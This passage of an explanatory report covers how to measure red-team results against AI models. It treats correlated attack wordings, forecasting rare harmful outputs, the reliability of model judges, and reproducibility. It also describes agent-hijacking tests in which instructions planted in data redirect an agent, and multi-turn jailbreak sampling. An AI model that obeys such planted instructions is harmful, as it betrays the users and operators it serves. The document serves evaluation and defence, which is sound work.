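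Zero successes are harder to interpret when an attack takes several steps. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a four-step task in which testers start an AI agent at each step ten times and all 40 attempts fail. A success chance of nearly 9% at every step would still produce that result 2.5% of the time. The implications for a real campaign depend on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row, and the result supports a claim that it has at most a 1% chance of completing the task in 169 attempts. If it keeps each step it has passed, the result supports that claim for only 10 attempts. Testers who report zero successes at a multi-step fraud should therefore state how much progress a customer loses when refused.

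### Two hundred variants of ten attacks

All the retailer's calculations so far assume that its tests are independent. Suppose the 200 tests were actually 10 attacks with 20 wordings each. When one wording of an attack works, the others are probably more likely to work too, so extra wordings add less information than new attacks would. In the extreme case, all 20 wordings of an attack succeed or fail together, and the retailer has only 10 independent observations. If none of the 200 tests succeeded, the upper bound on the attack success rate would then be 26%, compared with 1.5% for 200 independent tests.

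Real cases fall somewhere between. If ρ is the correlation between the results of two wordings of the same attack, and each attack has m wordings, then n tests are worth about n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ at 0.3, an invented but plausible value, the arithmetic strongly favours writing more attacks:

| Attacks | Wordings of each | Total tests | Equivalent independent tests |
|---|---|---|---|
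| 10 | 20 | 200 | 30 |
| 10 | 40 | 400 | 31 |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 54 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 200 |

Doubling the number of wordings of each attack doubles the cost of testing but makes the measured rate barely more certain. An automated tool advertised as having thousands of attacks may have very few independent ones, so a buyer should ask how many distinct methods they come from.

Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which use the results themselves to estimate the dependence, so testers don't have to guess ρ. The calculation starts with the ordinary squared standard error and adds a term for every pair of tests in the same group, which is the product of the two results' deviations from the overall average. When results in a group tend to deviate in the same direction, these products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. Using Anthropic models, Miller found that clustering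 tripled the standard error on a reading test with many questions about each passage, and nearly doubled it on a mathematics test that repeats each problem in several languages. On another reading test, it increased the standard error by only 10%.

The retailer's correction depends on how the six successes were spread across attacks. If all six were wordings of one attack, the standard error rises from 1.2 to 2.8 percentage points. If they came from six different attacks, there is no sign of clustering, so there is no reason to widen the interval. But ten groups are too few for a trustworthy correction, so in either case the retailer should test more attacks rather than refine the formula. The same reasoning applies to repeated attempts. Fifty runs of each of 200 goals make 200 groups of 50, and an analyst who treats them as 10,000 independent tests will report an interval that is far too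 narrow.

A hierarchical model accounts for the dependence by giving each attack its own success rate and treating those rates as draws from a wider population. It estimates the population's average rate and how much rates vary between attacks. When an attack has had only a few attempts, the model pulls that attack's estimated rate towards the average, so two lucky successes in two attempts aren't reported as a rate of 100%.

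NIST recommends considering models of this kind, called generalised linear mixed models, and demonstrated them on 22 language models and three benchmarks. The mixed models gave narrower intervals than plain averages but required more assumptions, some of which an analyst can check against the data. They also separate differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The language models averaged about 83% on two reasoning tasks, but on one they were fairly consistent on each question and varied more between questions, while on the other the reverse was true. For a red team, the same separation would show whether a few attacks succeed reliably or many succeed occasionally.

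NIST wrote its guidance for benchmarks, and NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document on AI evaluations hosted by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, excludes red-team testing. The statistical methods can still be applied to red teaming without much trouble. Deciding which attacks belong in the same group is difficult, because two prompts with no words in common may exploit the same weakness.

### Failures too rare to appear in a test

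A test of 300 goals will probably miss a failure that happens once in 50,000 conversations, but a large retailer's assistant might hold 50,000 conversations in a week. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such failures from tests in which none had occurred. They estimated each prompt's chance of producing the failure, which they call its elicitation probability, to see how close the most dangerous prompts came to producing it.

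They then extrapolate from the ten highest probabilities. Extreme value theory suggests that if p is the probability for the most dangerous prompt in a group, −ln p will shrink by a roughly constant factor each time the group grows tenfold. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 succeeds 0.1% of the time and the worst in 1,000 succeeds 1% of the time. Then −ln p falls from 6.9 to 4.6, which is two thirds of its earlier value. Applying the same factor twice more gives forecasts of 4.6% for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 13% for the worst in 100,000.

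To check the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 requests for instructions on each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 requests and compared them with the results in sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast for the worst request was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, against 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the requests. These results are good for such a long extrapolation, but the misses were large. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so the 28% of forecasts outside the factor of ten must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of these errors were in forecasts of tiny probabilities, where being wrong by a factor of a thousand may not change a decision.

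The data the method needs are a more practical obstacle. In most of the experiments, Jones and colleagues read the chance of one particular harmful answer from the model's internal probabilities, which outside testers often can't see. Their smaller experiment used repeated sampling instead and needed at least 100 runs of each request. In 75% of cases, it correctly forecast whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time. The method also assumes that the mix of requests is the same in deployment as in the test and that people don't adapt to the model's replies, though Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real adversaries may.

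When harmful outputs are very rare, ordinary sampling usually finds none, so the lower bound on their probability is zero. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method that steers the model's word choices towards harmful outputs and uses those it finds to calculate a rigorous lower bound above zero. This bound can prove that a system is worse than its owner hoped, but it can't show that the system is safe.

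There are far too many possible conversations to test them all. Testers could bound the chance of failure in a single turn and multiply across turns, but *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) points out that this bound weakens exponentially as the conversation gets longer.

Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, avoid the multiplication by sampling whole conversations. They took 68 harmful objectives in chemistry, biology and cybercrime, and had language models write roughly 100 milder, related questions for each. They then defined rules for drawing random sequences of these questions. One rule picks questions independently and sometimes adds a known jailbreak. Another adapts to the target, tending to move closer to the harmful objective after an answer and back away after a refusal. For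 each combination of objective and rule, they drew 50 conversations, had GPT-4o judge the responses, and calculated a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the chance that a conversation drawn by that rule would produce a harmful answer.

For cybercrime under the jailbreak rule, the median interval was 72% to 94% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0% to 7.1% for Amazon's Nova Premier. Nova Premier's interval is exactly the one for no successes in 50 conversations, so it reflects the sample size as much as the model's safety. Fifty conversations are enough to show that a system is very weak, but certifying a strong one takes more. The choice of rule also mattered. Claude Sonnet 4's median interval for cybercrime was 2.8% to 21% under the jailbreak rule and 20% to 47% under the adaptive rule.

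Wang and colleagues describe their intervals as certificates, and each is mathematically sound on its own. But with four rules and 68 objectives, each model has 272 intervals, and at 95% confidence as many as 14 of them could be expected to miss the true value. Someone who picks the most alarming of the 272 needs a stricter standard. The guarantee also applies to GPT-4o's verdicts, so it does not account for any that are mistaken.

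### Attacks outside the sample

Wang and colleagues' adaptive rule shows that statistics can cover an attacker who reacts to refusals, if testers specify those reactions before sampling starts. Real attackers can change how they react. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues rely on a corresponding condition, which they call the transport assumption, that the chance of success at every point in a real campaign is no higher than the one the testers measured. They state that their test does not check this. Jones and colleagues need a similar assumption to extrapolate, and the retailer needs one to apply its range of 1.4% to 6.4% to next month's customers.

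More tests of the same kind do not support that assumption. Suppose the retailer ran 20,000 goals and narrowed its interval to between 2.8% and 3.2%. If a customer then found a way of phrasing requests that worked 40% of the time, the interval would still be correct for the attacks the testers had sampled, but the retailer would be paying out on the new attack.

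## Can the scoring of attacks be trusted?

A confidence interval around the retailer's 3% allows for luck in the choice of goals, but it assumes that all six recorded successes were real and that the other 194 attempts failed. If the judge makes mistakes, testing more goals will narrow the interval around the wrong number.

### Four kinds of judge

A human rater can recognise a breach that nobody anticipated, which is why researchers usually measure other judges against human labels. But raters have to interpret the owner's policy. Suppose the retailer's assistant replies, "I can't refund this order, but the system would accept it if you reported the item as damaged." One rater may record a failed attack because the assistant issued no refund, and another may record a success because it explained how to cheat. Agreement between raters depends a lot on the task. *When the Judge Changes, So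 Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports human agreement of 0.92 for choosing the better of two chatbot answers and 0.56 for grading answers to technical questions, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Neither dataset involved attacks, but applying a loosely worded policy could easily be as hard as grading the technical answers.

A keyword rule searches the response for particular words, such as the phrases that models use to refuse. It costs almost nothing to run and always gives the same response the same verdict, but the choice of words to list is subjective. If a rule counts every response without a listed refusal phrase as a successful attack, it will miscount refusals that are worded differently. Such rules are still common. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 82% of the judges built into Garak, a popular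 open-source program that attacks models automatically and scores the results, are rule-based.

A language model can cope with wording that nobody thought to put on a list. Human judgement still enters through the instructions the model follows, the choice of model and, less obviously, the software that turns its answer into a verdict. In one of Yang and colleagues' experiments, two models debated which of two answers was better, and whenever the program couldn't read a first-round verdict, it recorded a win for answer A. The program didn't save the raw responses, so nobody can tell how many of the results came from that default.

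A check of system state scores an attack by what changed in the system, regardless of what the assistant wrote. The retailer's testers can query the payment system after each attempt to see whether it issued a refund. *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that cybersecurity benchmarks mostly use checks like this. A typical check looks for a secret string that an attacker can obtain only by breaking in, or inspects the output of the attacker's program.

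These checks are the hardest to argue with, but testers have to choose which state to check. If they look only for refunds, they will miss an assistant that gives out store credit instead, and counting every refund will include some that the policy allows. They also have to decide when to look, because a refund may still be pending when the conversation ends. If the payment system is down during the test, the assistant may try to pay a fraudster and leave no refund to find.

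Disclosure is harder to detect with a state check, because reading out a stranger's address changes nothing in the customer database. The access log would show that the assistant looked up the address, but the assistant may then have refused to reveal it. The retailer therefore needs a state check for refunds and a person or a language model to judge privacy breaches, so its single percentage combines results from methods with different weaknesses.

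### Agreement beyond chance

Testers usually assess a judge by comparing its verdicts with another judge's. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of responses on which the two verdicts match. Raw agreement is misleading when nearly all attacks fail, because two judges who each flag a few responses at random will still agree on almost every response.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p_o is the raw agreement and p_e is the agreement that chance would produce, then

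κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

p_e is the agreement we would expect if each judge flagged the same number of responses but picked them at random. If judge A flags 5 of 200 responses and judge B flags 4, they would both flag a given response with probability 0.025 × 0.02 and both pass it with probability 0.975 × 0.98, so p_e is the sum, 95.6%. In the first row of the table below, the judges' actual agreement is 95.5%, which is no better than chance.

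| Both say breach | Only A says breach | Only B says breach | Both say safe | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 4 | 191 | 95.5% | −0.02 |
| 6 | 5 | 4 | 185 | 95.5% | 0.55 |
| 95 | 5 | 4 | 96 | 95.5% | 0.91 |

The judges disagree on nine responses in every row, but in the top row they don't agree on any breach. An engineer using their results would get two entirely different lists of what to fix.

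Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance agreement. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives about 0. Unlike basic kappa, it can handle more than two judges and can count scores of 4 and 5 as a smaller disagreement than scores of 1 and 5.

Both statistics become unstable when breaches are rare. If the judges in the top row had agreed on one breach and 190 safe responses, kappa would have risen from −0.02 to 0.16. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) reports similar instability when language models judged whether answers to requests for advice were refusals, first in English and then in five translations. The judges Command A and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave matching labels 99.89% and 99.88% of the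 time, but their alphas were 0.00 and 0.86. Hardly any of the answers were refusals, so a handful of labels determined each alpha. Testers should publish all four counts, as in the table, so that readers can see how many breaches the statistic rests on.

A large gap between raw agreement and kappa can have causes other than chance agreement. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 model judges on a benchmark of human preferences and found that raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points. A judge with 85% raw agreement had a kappa of about 0.48. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they put at about one third, but with that value the kappa formula gives 0.78 for this judge. Their raw figure leaves out comparisons that people called ties. If their kappa includes those comparisons, that could explain much of the remaining gap.

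### Same responses, different judges

Erez and colleagues tested how much the choice of judge matters. They ran Garak against three models (Mistral Small, Command A and GPT-5-mini), with up to 100 prompts in each of 25 attack categories, and repeated each run three times, which produced about 23,000 responses. They scored every response twice, once with Garak's default judges and once with Grok 4.1, a language model that followed a general description of a successful attack.

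Erez and colleagues counted a category as unstable if the two verdicts differed on more than 5% of its responses, and 22 of the 25 categories were unstable. That threshold is strict, since a careful person and a good model could easily differ on 5% of responses. It is more worrying that the judges disagreed on more than half the responses in six categories, and on 97% in one of them, called Misleading. Two judges guessing at random would have agreed more often, so these two were probably applying nearly opposite definitions of success.

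To find out which judge was right more often, the researchers had GPT-5.2 label the responses in the 22 unstable categories. It followed a written procedure without seeing the earlier verdicts. Garak's default judges matched its labels 72% of the time, and Grok 4.1 matched them 89% of the time. The paper reports these figures as accuracy, but they measure agreement with a third judge, which might share Grok's mistakes.

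The researchers checked that third judge against the paper's first author on 200 responses, and the two agreed on 93%, with a kappa of 0.85. Nobody else labelled the sample, so we can't tell how often a second person would have agreed. The check still supports the main comparison. If GPT-5.2 was wrong about 7% of all the responses, the true accuracy of Garak's judges was between 65% and 79%, and Grok's was between 82% and 96%, so Grok comes out ahead even if every error in the reference labels favoured it.

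Results for single categories are less reliable. The sample had only about eight responses per category, and GPT-5.2 wrongly labeled four responses in the Encoding category as successful attacks, so its labels in that category may often be wrong.

Erez and colleagues also say that reported success rates can vary by up to 33 percentage points either way, depending on the judge. This figure is a limit on how much the rates from two judges, Grok and GPT-5.2, could differ, not a difference that the researchers observed. They drew a band around each rate that extends in each direction by the share of responses on which the two judges disagreed. If the judges disagree on 33% of responses, their success rates differ by 33 points only if all the disagreements go the same way, and are identical if half go each way. By the same calculation, the band should extend about 40 points in each direction for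 the Topic category, where the judges agreed on only 59.5% of responses.

Garak's own judges were more accurate than Grok in four of the 22 categories, including Leak Replay, which tests whether a model repeats text from its training data. Comparing strings is a sensible way to detect that. Using Grok only in the categories where it improved accuracy the most raised overall accuracy from 72% to 82% and added 15 cents per scan. Replacing 17 of the default judges raised it to 89.9%. Replacing all 22 was slightly less accurate and added $5.25 to a scan that cost about $15.

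### What model judges disagree about

Some judges disagree because they apply different standards, and averaging their scores won't resolve that. Vishnubhotla and colleagues, working for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, had six language models judge answers to about 350 requests. Some requests concerned violence, crime or self-harm, and others asked for advice or decisions in regulated fields such as finance. The models assessed each answer on six criteria, including whether it was a refusal, whether it was safe and whether it had enough warnings.

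On the English answers about violence and crime, the judges' alpha was 0.90 for refusal and 0.60 for safety. On the advice answers, it was −0.04 for safety, even though raw agreement was 74%. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most of the advice unsafe, reasoning that a language model shouldn't give such advice at all, while the other judges marked most of it safe. The owner of the system has to decide which standard to apply. Vishnubhotla and colleagues had no human labels, so they could show that the judges interpreted "safe" differently but not which judge was right.

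The same judge could also rate the same content differently. Gemini 2.5 Flash marked a Hindi translation unsafe for lacking warnings, but passed the English original, which also lacked them. A retailer with customers in several languages should check its judge in each one. Some inconsistencies in the study were reasonable, though. Judges also scored ten rewritten versions of each advice answer, including a more enthusiastic endorsement and a more cautious one, and a judge could reasonably find the cautious version safer.

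A newer or larger judge doesn't necessarily solve these problems. Yang and colleagues tested four sizes of Qwen3 and four releases of MiniMax M2 as judges of the same responses. Of 18 comparisons between neighbouring versions, only two showed a clear gain after correction for the number of tests, and both were between the smallest Qwen3 model and the next size up. On one dataset the largest Qwen3 model scored slightly lower than the smallest, at 76.9% against 77.9%. None of these judges was as recent as Opus 5, and a stronger model may well make fewer mistakes. But an organisation that upgrades its judge can't assume that the new verdicts are better, and the attack success rate it measures may change even if the target system hasn't.

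Adding more judges also doesn't help much if they make the same mistakes. When Yang and colleagues sampled several verdicts from the same MiniMax model and took the majority, the correlation between errors was about 0.7. By the formula for wordings of the same attack, five such votes are equivalent to about 1.3 independent ones. For Qwen3 judges, the correlation was around 0.95, making five votes equivalent to barely more than one. Panels of different models also gained less than they would have with independent errors.

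Norman and colleagues show that repeating a judgement is a poor test of a judge, because a biased judge can still be consistent. They asked models which of two answers was better and then swapped the order. Qwen 3 8B gave almost identical verdicts when asked again, with a test–retest reliability of 0.992, but it also had the strongest position bias of the 21 judges. It chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time, where an unbiased judge would be close to 50%. Most attack scoring looks at one response at a time, so position bias seldom arises, but a judge can repeat any other mistake just as consistently.

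Norman and colleagues also found that a judge's success on one kind of task was a poor predictor of its success on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges at matching human preferences but 20th on questions with objectively correct answers. If a supplier cites a judge's accuracy on general chatbot answers, that is weak evidence of how well the judge would recognise a fraudulent refund.

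*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from the research institute RAND that looks for such weaknesses by editing the responses that judges score. Some edits make a safe response harmful, which should change the judge's verdict. Others alter only the wording, length or layout, and the verdict should stay the same. None of the four judges tested was reliable on every benchmark. The researchers tested layout changes, such as extra blank lines and spaces, on three of the four benchmarks, and on two of these the judges had their lowest average scores on those changes.

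In the test closest to the retailer's situation, the researchers edited records of AI agents at work to show the agents breaking rules. As the judge, Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11 of 16 violations. Three other models each caught 14, which still means missing one in eight. With so few records, the Wilson intervals are 44% to 86% and 64% to 97%, so the ranking is very uncertain.

### From judge errors to a wrong rate

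Two numbers describe a judge's errors. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it flags. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it flags by mistake. If α is the true success rate, flagged attempts come from two groups. Real successes make up α of all attempts and the judge flags TPR of them, while failures make up 1 − α and the judge flags FPR of them. On average, then,

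observed rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Suppose the retailer runs 1,000 attempts with a true success rate of 3%, and its judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05. The judge flags 27 of the 30 real successes and about 48.5 of the 970 failures. That makes 75.5 flags, so the testers report a success rate of about 7.6%, more than twice the true rate. The judge is right on nearly 95% of attempts, but failures outnumber successes by about 32 to 1, so its 5% error rate on failures produces more flags than the successes do.

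| True rate | Observed rate | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 100% |
| 1% | 5.9% | 85% |
| 3% | 7.6% | 64% |
| 10% | 13.5% | 33% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 5% |

The same judge gives a nearly correct rate for a very weak system but a useless one for a strong system. Cutting the true rate from 3% to 1% would prevent two thirds of the fraud, but the observed rate would fall only from 7.6% to 5.9%, which the retailer could easily put down to chance.

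False positives also build up over repeated attempts. Suppose testers count a goal as achieved when any of ten attempts succeeds. A judge with a false positive rate of 5% will then report success on about 40% of goals against a system that never fails, if its errors are independent. If the judge instead keeps misreading the same kind of refusal, the false positives will fall on fewer goals, but the testers will have no sign that those goals aren't real weaknesses. A curve of success rate against number of attempts can therefore rise partly because the judge has more chances to be wrong.

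If the testers know the judge's error rates, they can rearrange the formula to recover the true rate:

α = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

An observed rate of 7.55% gives (0.0755 − 0.05) / 0.85, or 3%. The method needs a TPR above the FPR, since a judge that flags successes and failures at the same rate provides no information.

The formula can give impossible rates. If this judge had scored the retailer's original test and flagged 6 of 200 attempts, the corrected rate would be −2.4%. This could happen without a calculation error, because even if every attack had failed, a judge with an FPR of 5% would flag six or fewer of the 200 attempts about 12% of the time. The testers could conclude only that the true rate was low or that their estimate of the FPR was too high.

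A precise correction needs a precise FPR, which takes a lot of labelling. Suppose the judge wrongly flagged 10 of 200 failed attacks, giving an estimated FPR of 5%. The Wilson interval for the FPR runs from 2.7% to 9.0%, and putting those values into the correction gives a true rate from 0% to 5.5%. Running more attacks would not narrow that range, because the uncertainty comes from the estimate of the judge's FPR.

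A judge's FPR can be higher than 5%. In the human check by Erez and colleagues, GPT-5.2 counted 10 attacks as successes that the person considered failures, and missed 4 that the person considered successes. Together with the kappa of 0.85, these counts imply an FPR between about 7% and 14%. That was acceptable for comparing two other judges on a sample with many successes, but a judge with that FPR could not measure an attack success rate of 3%.

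### When the errors differ between systems

A biased judge is good enough for comparing two systems only if its error rates are the same on both. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems with a true success rate of 50% and a judge that is 80% accurate on each. On average, the judge reports a success rate of 46% for the first system and 60% for the second. Its TPR and FPR must therefore be 0.76 and 0.16 on the first system and 0.90 and 0.30 on the second. Its accuracy is the same on both because the additional misses on the first system offset the additional false alarms on the second.

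The retailer could run into this when it rewrites the assistant's instructions. Suppose the new instructions make the assistant refuse more gently and explain at greater length what the customer could do instead, and the judge sometimes misclassifies these refusals as help. If the true rate stays at 3% but the FPR rises from 5% to 8%, the observed rate will rise from 7.6% to 10.5%, and the retailer may abandon a harmless change. The retailer could also overlook a real improvement. If the rewrite halves the true rate from 6% to 3% while the FPR rises from 5% to 7.5%, the observed rate will fall only from 10.1% to 10.0%.

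Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which a rule-based judge and a GPT-4 judge both often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive safe responses for harmful ones, a mistake they rarely made with other models. Other research has found that model judges can favour their own outputs. Some jailbreaks also add strings of nonsense to a request, which may cause the model to produce rambling text that common judges score as success, making the attack look more effective than it is.

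### Where judges do well

Judges are more dependable when the question is narrow. The six models in the Canadian study largely agreed on which answers to violent requests were refusals. Dev and colleagues found that judges were more reliable on two benchmarks of harmful content with yes-or-no verdicts than on student essays scored from 1 to 6. In Norman and colleagues' tests on questions with objectively correct answers, Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.875 against the reference labels, so a strong model can evidently judge well when the standard is clear.

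A detailed rubric is meant to create those conditions for a broad question. In the SecRespond benchmark from Wang and colleagues, AI agents investigate a hacked computer and write reports on what happened and how to repair it. The benchmark measures defense rather than attack success, but the scoring problem is similar. Graders could apply different standards if asked only whether a report is good, so security experts divided the task into 280 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, a report can earn one detection point each for finding the problem, giving sufficient evidence and identifying the right cause. It can earn two more points for a repair plan that is correct and complete. Three models score every checkpoint, and the benchmark averages their scores.

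The scoring is still partly subjective, because somebody has to decide what counts as sufficient evidence. All three judges are also among the 23 models that the benchmark ranks, though favouritism doesn't seem to dominate the results, since one of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, finished close to the bottom. The main advantage of this scoring method is that when two judges differ, they differ on a specific point that an expert can check.

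High agreement on a validation sample may overstate how well a judge will do in use. Researchers have good reason to sample evenly across high and low scores, because a random sample might contain almost no successes, but doing so also raises kappa. A judge that gives the right verdict on 97% of successes and 97% of failures has a kappa of 0.94 against the correct labels when the sample has equal numbers of each. On the retailer's attempts, where 3% succeed, the same judge has a kappa of 0.65, and about half its flags are false. Anyone quoting a kappa should also give the share of successes in the sample, and preferably the judge's TPR and FPR, which don't depend on that share as long as the sampled successes and failures are typical.

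### Repairing the rate

The easiest improvement is to write down the success criteria before anyone scores a response. For each goal, the retailer should state what counts as a breach and settle likely borderline cases, such as store credit, a pending refund, or advice on how to cheat. Some cases will still be unclear, so raters need a way to mark them as undecided and send them to the policy owner. If a goal produces many undecided cases, it probably needs rewriting.

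Two people should then separately score a sample of the same records. Neither should know which version of the assistant produced a record, or how the other person or the automated judge scored it. A rater who knows that a record comes from the version with the new filter may expect the attack to have failed. The testers should calculate agreement before the raters discuss their scores, because agreement afterwards shows only that they reached a compromise. Raters can agree that an attack succeeded but disagree about how serious it was, so they should record success and severity separately.

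Testers can also use the human labels to correct for the automated judge's errors, but they need a labeled sample from each system they compare. A TPR and FPR measured on last year's assistant may be wrong for this year's. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's performance separately for each target system and, where relevant, each method of attack.

When successes are rare, choosing which records to label matters more than labelling many. In the example with 1,000 attempts, the judge flagged about 76. People can read all of those in a day or two and would find 27 real successes, which removes the false positives without estimating the FPR. They should also read a random sample of the roughly 924 attempts that the judge did not flag, to look for misses. If they read 300 and find none, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the unflagged attempts were successes,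 or at most nine. The true rate among the 1,000 attempts would then lie between 2.7% and 3.6%. This range is much narrower than the 0% to 5.5% from the correction formula, and it requires people to read fewer than 400 records. It does not include the uncertainty from the choice of goals.

A retailer that publishes a corrected rate should publish the raw rate and the labelled counts with it, so that others can repeat the correction. It should also keep the responses. When it later replaces its judge, it can score the old responses with the new judge and see how much of any change in the rate came from the replacement.

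## What makes a red-team result repeatable?

The quickest way for an auditor to check the retailer's claim that 6 of 200 attacks on its support assistant succeeded is to recompute the rate from the saved records. This needs no access to the assistant and should give exactly the same answer. It catches counting mistakes, such as a goal that appears twice in the list or a crashed attempt that the testers logged as a failed attack. Recomputing can't show whether the assistant would respond the same way tomorrow.

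To find that out, the auditor has to rerun the test with the same messages, target system and judge. The result should be close to the original but needn't match it exactly. If every goal had a 3% chance of success, a rerun would produce between 2 and 11 successes about 96% of the time, so a result of 9 would be no cause for concern. A result of 40 would mean the system had changed or the testers had failed to record something that mattered.

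The auditor could also hire a new team to write its own attacks under the same threat model. The teams' success rates will differ because their attacks do, so the auditor should compare conclusions, for example that fewer than one in ten single-message frauds succeed. If both teams reach that conclusion, it probably doesn't depend on one group's ideas. This check comes closest to what the retailer wants to know, since real fraudsters bring their own ideas. If the new team succeeds on 30% of its goals, and its verdicts are sound, the retailer should plan around the higher figure, because a fraudster could do what that team did.

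Researchers use words such as "reproducible" and "replicable" for these checks, but some fields use them in opposite senses. It is safer to say what the testers repeated.

### What to record

Nobody can rerun a test without knowing its conditions. For the retailer's assistant, the record should cover at least these:

| Condition | What to record | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, provider, dates of the test | Different versions can share a product name |
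| Instructions | The full text the retailer gives the model | One added sentence can change what the assistant refuses |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, reasoning mode, length limit, any random seed | These affect both the replies and how much they vary |
| Tools and filters | Permissions, filter versions and thresholds, contents of the test database | An assistant without refund powers can't pay a fraudster |
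| Attacks | Every message, or the generator's version, instructions and settings | Different attacks measure different weaknesses |
| Attack budget | Attempts, turns, time or computing power per goal | More tries usually achieve more goals |
| Stopping rule | When testers give up on a goal, and when they end the test | Stopping at a success can inflate the rate |
| Judge | Rubric, model version, instructions, handling of unreadable verdicts | A new judge can change the rate when the assistant hasn't changed |
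| Attempts | Every transcript, tool call, error and score | Nobody can recompute or rescore the result without them |

The stopping rule is probably the easiest detail for testers to overlook. If they attack a system that fails 2% of the time, stop at their first success, and report one success divided by the number of attempts, the reported rate will average about 8% over many such tests, because early successes produce very high rates. Fixing the number of attempts in advance avoids this bias.

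The budget should also limit computing power when the attacker is a program. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that raising AI agents' computing limit changed both their measured capability and the field's apparent rate of progress. Similarly, raising an attacking agent's limit could make an unchanged assistant look weaker.

Records also need protection from well-meaning edits. Salesforce recommends letting many teams read the test data but few change it, giving each item a unique identifier, and tracking where it came from. It also recommends running tests through code, since sending hundreds of messages by hand doesn't scale. The retailer should check that its code reaches the assistant through the same filters as the chat window. Otherwise, even repeatable results won't apply to the system customers use.

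### Why the same message can get a different answer

Most companies use language models that run on the provider's computers. The provider can change the model behind a product name, add a filter, or send some requests to a smaller model, and customers may not notice. Requesting a dated version helps, but it may keep only the model constant while the provider's filters and software can still change. Providers also retire old versions, and then nobody outside the provider can rerun the test.

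Testers sometimes try to remove the remaining variation by setting the temperature to zero. A language model writes by calculating a probability for each possible next word or word fragment, and temperature controls how often it picks a less likely one. At zero it always picks the most likely one, so identical calculations should give identical text.

The calculations aren't always identical, however. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can affect the total. With four significant figures, adding 0.4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and the total then rounds to 1,001. A provider's computers process many customers' requests together, and the order of additions can depend on the hardware and on how many requests arrive at once. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which word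 the model picks when two are almost equally likely, and everything it writes afterwards may then differ too.

An assistant with tools can also vary for other reasons, such as a changed order status or a slow database. Temperature zero is the wrong setting for estimating risk if customers use the assistant at another temperature. The retailer should test with the settings customers get and repeat the attempts to measure how much the results vary.

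### Old attacks and new attackers

A fixed list of attacks is easy to rerun, but its results become less informative over time. Engineers write filters that block those particular attacks, and if the list is public, a developer may train on it, either deliberately or because it was in data collected from the web. The measured attack success rate then falls faster than the real risk.

The US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST, demonstrated the problem in January 2025. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes a test of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) in AgentDojo, a public set of simulated workplaces. The agent receives a legitimate task, such as handling email, and encounters data in which an attacker has planted other instructions. The attack succeeds if the agent carries them out.

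The upgraded model resisted the known attacks much better than its predecessor. The American team then worked with the UK institute to develop new attacks specifically for the upgraded model. They developed the attacks on a random subset of the tasks in one simulated workplace and tested them on tasks they had held back. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one 81%. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three simulated workplaces.

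We can't infer much about current models from those percentages, but the method remains useful. The team measured success on held-back tasks, so the jump to 81% can't be explained by attacks that worked only on the tasks used to develop them. Anyone with a copy of the finished attacks could rerun the measurement. The development would be harder to repeat. CAISI doesn't say how many hours it took, so another team couldn't tell whether it had made the same effort.

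CAISI's later *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* draws on many more attackers. In a contest run by Gray Swan, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models, and they succeeded at least once against every model. Each model faced about 19,000 attempts on average, so one success is an easy threshold to reach. The number of successful attacks differed sharply between models.

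Attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on weaker ones too, but attacks developed on weaker models were less likely to work on robust ones. A fixed list of attacks collected against a weak model could therefore make a robust model look almost invulnerable. The robust model's owner would learn more from attacks developed against a system at least as robust.

### Keeping a trend while the attacks change

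The retailer can use both fixed and new attacks if it reports their results separately. It keeps one frozen set of goals and messages and runs it on every release. If more of these attacks succeed after an update, the update has probably reopened old weaknesses. For each major release, people who haven't tuned the assistant's defences also write a fresh set to the same specification and keep it private until the test. The success rate of the fresh attacks is the better guide to what a new fraudster could do. Afterwards the retailer can add those attacks to its frozen set, but it should give the enlarged set a new version number and start a new trend line.

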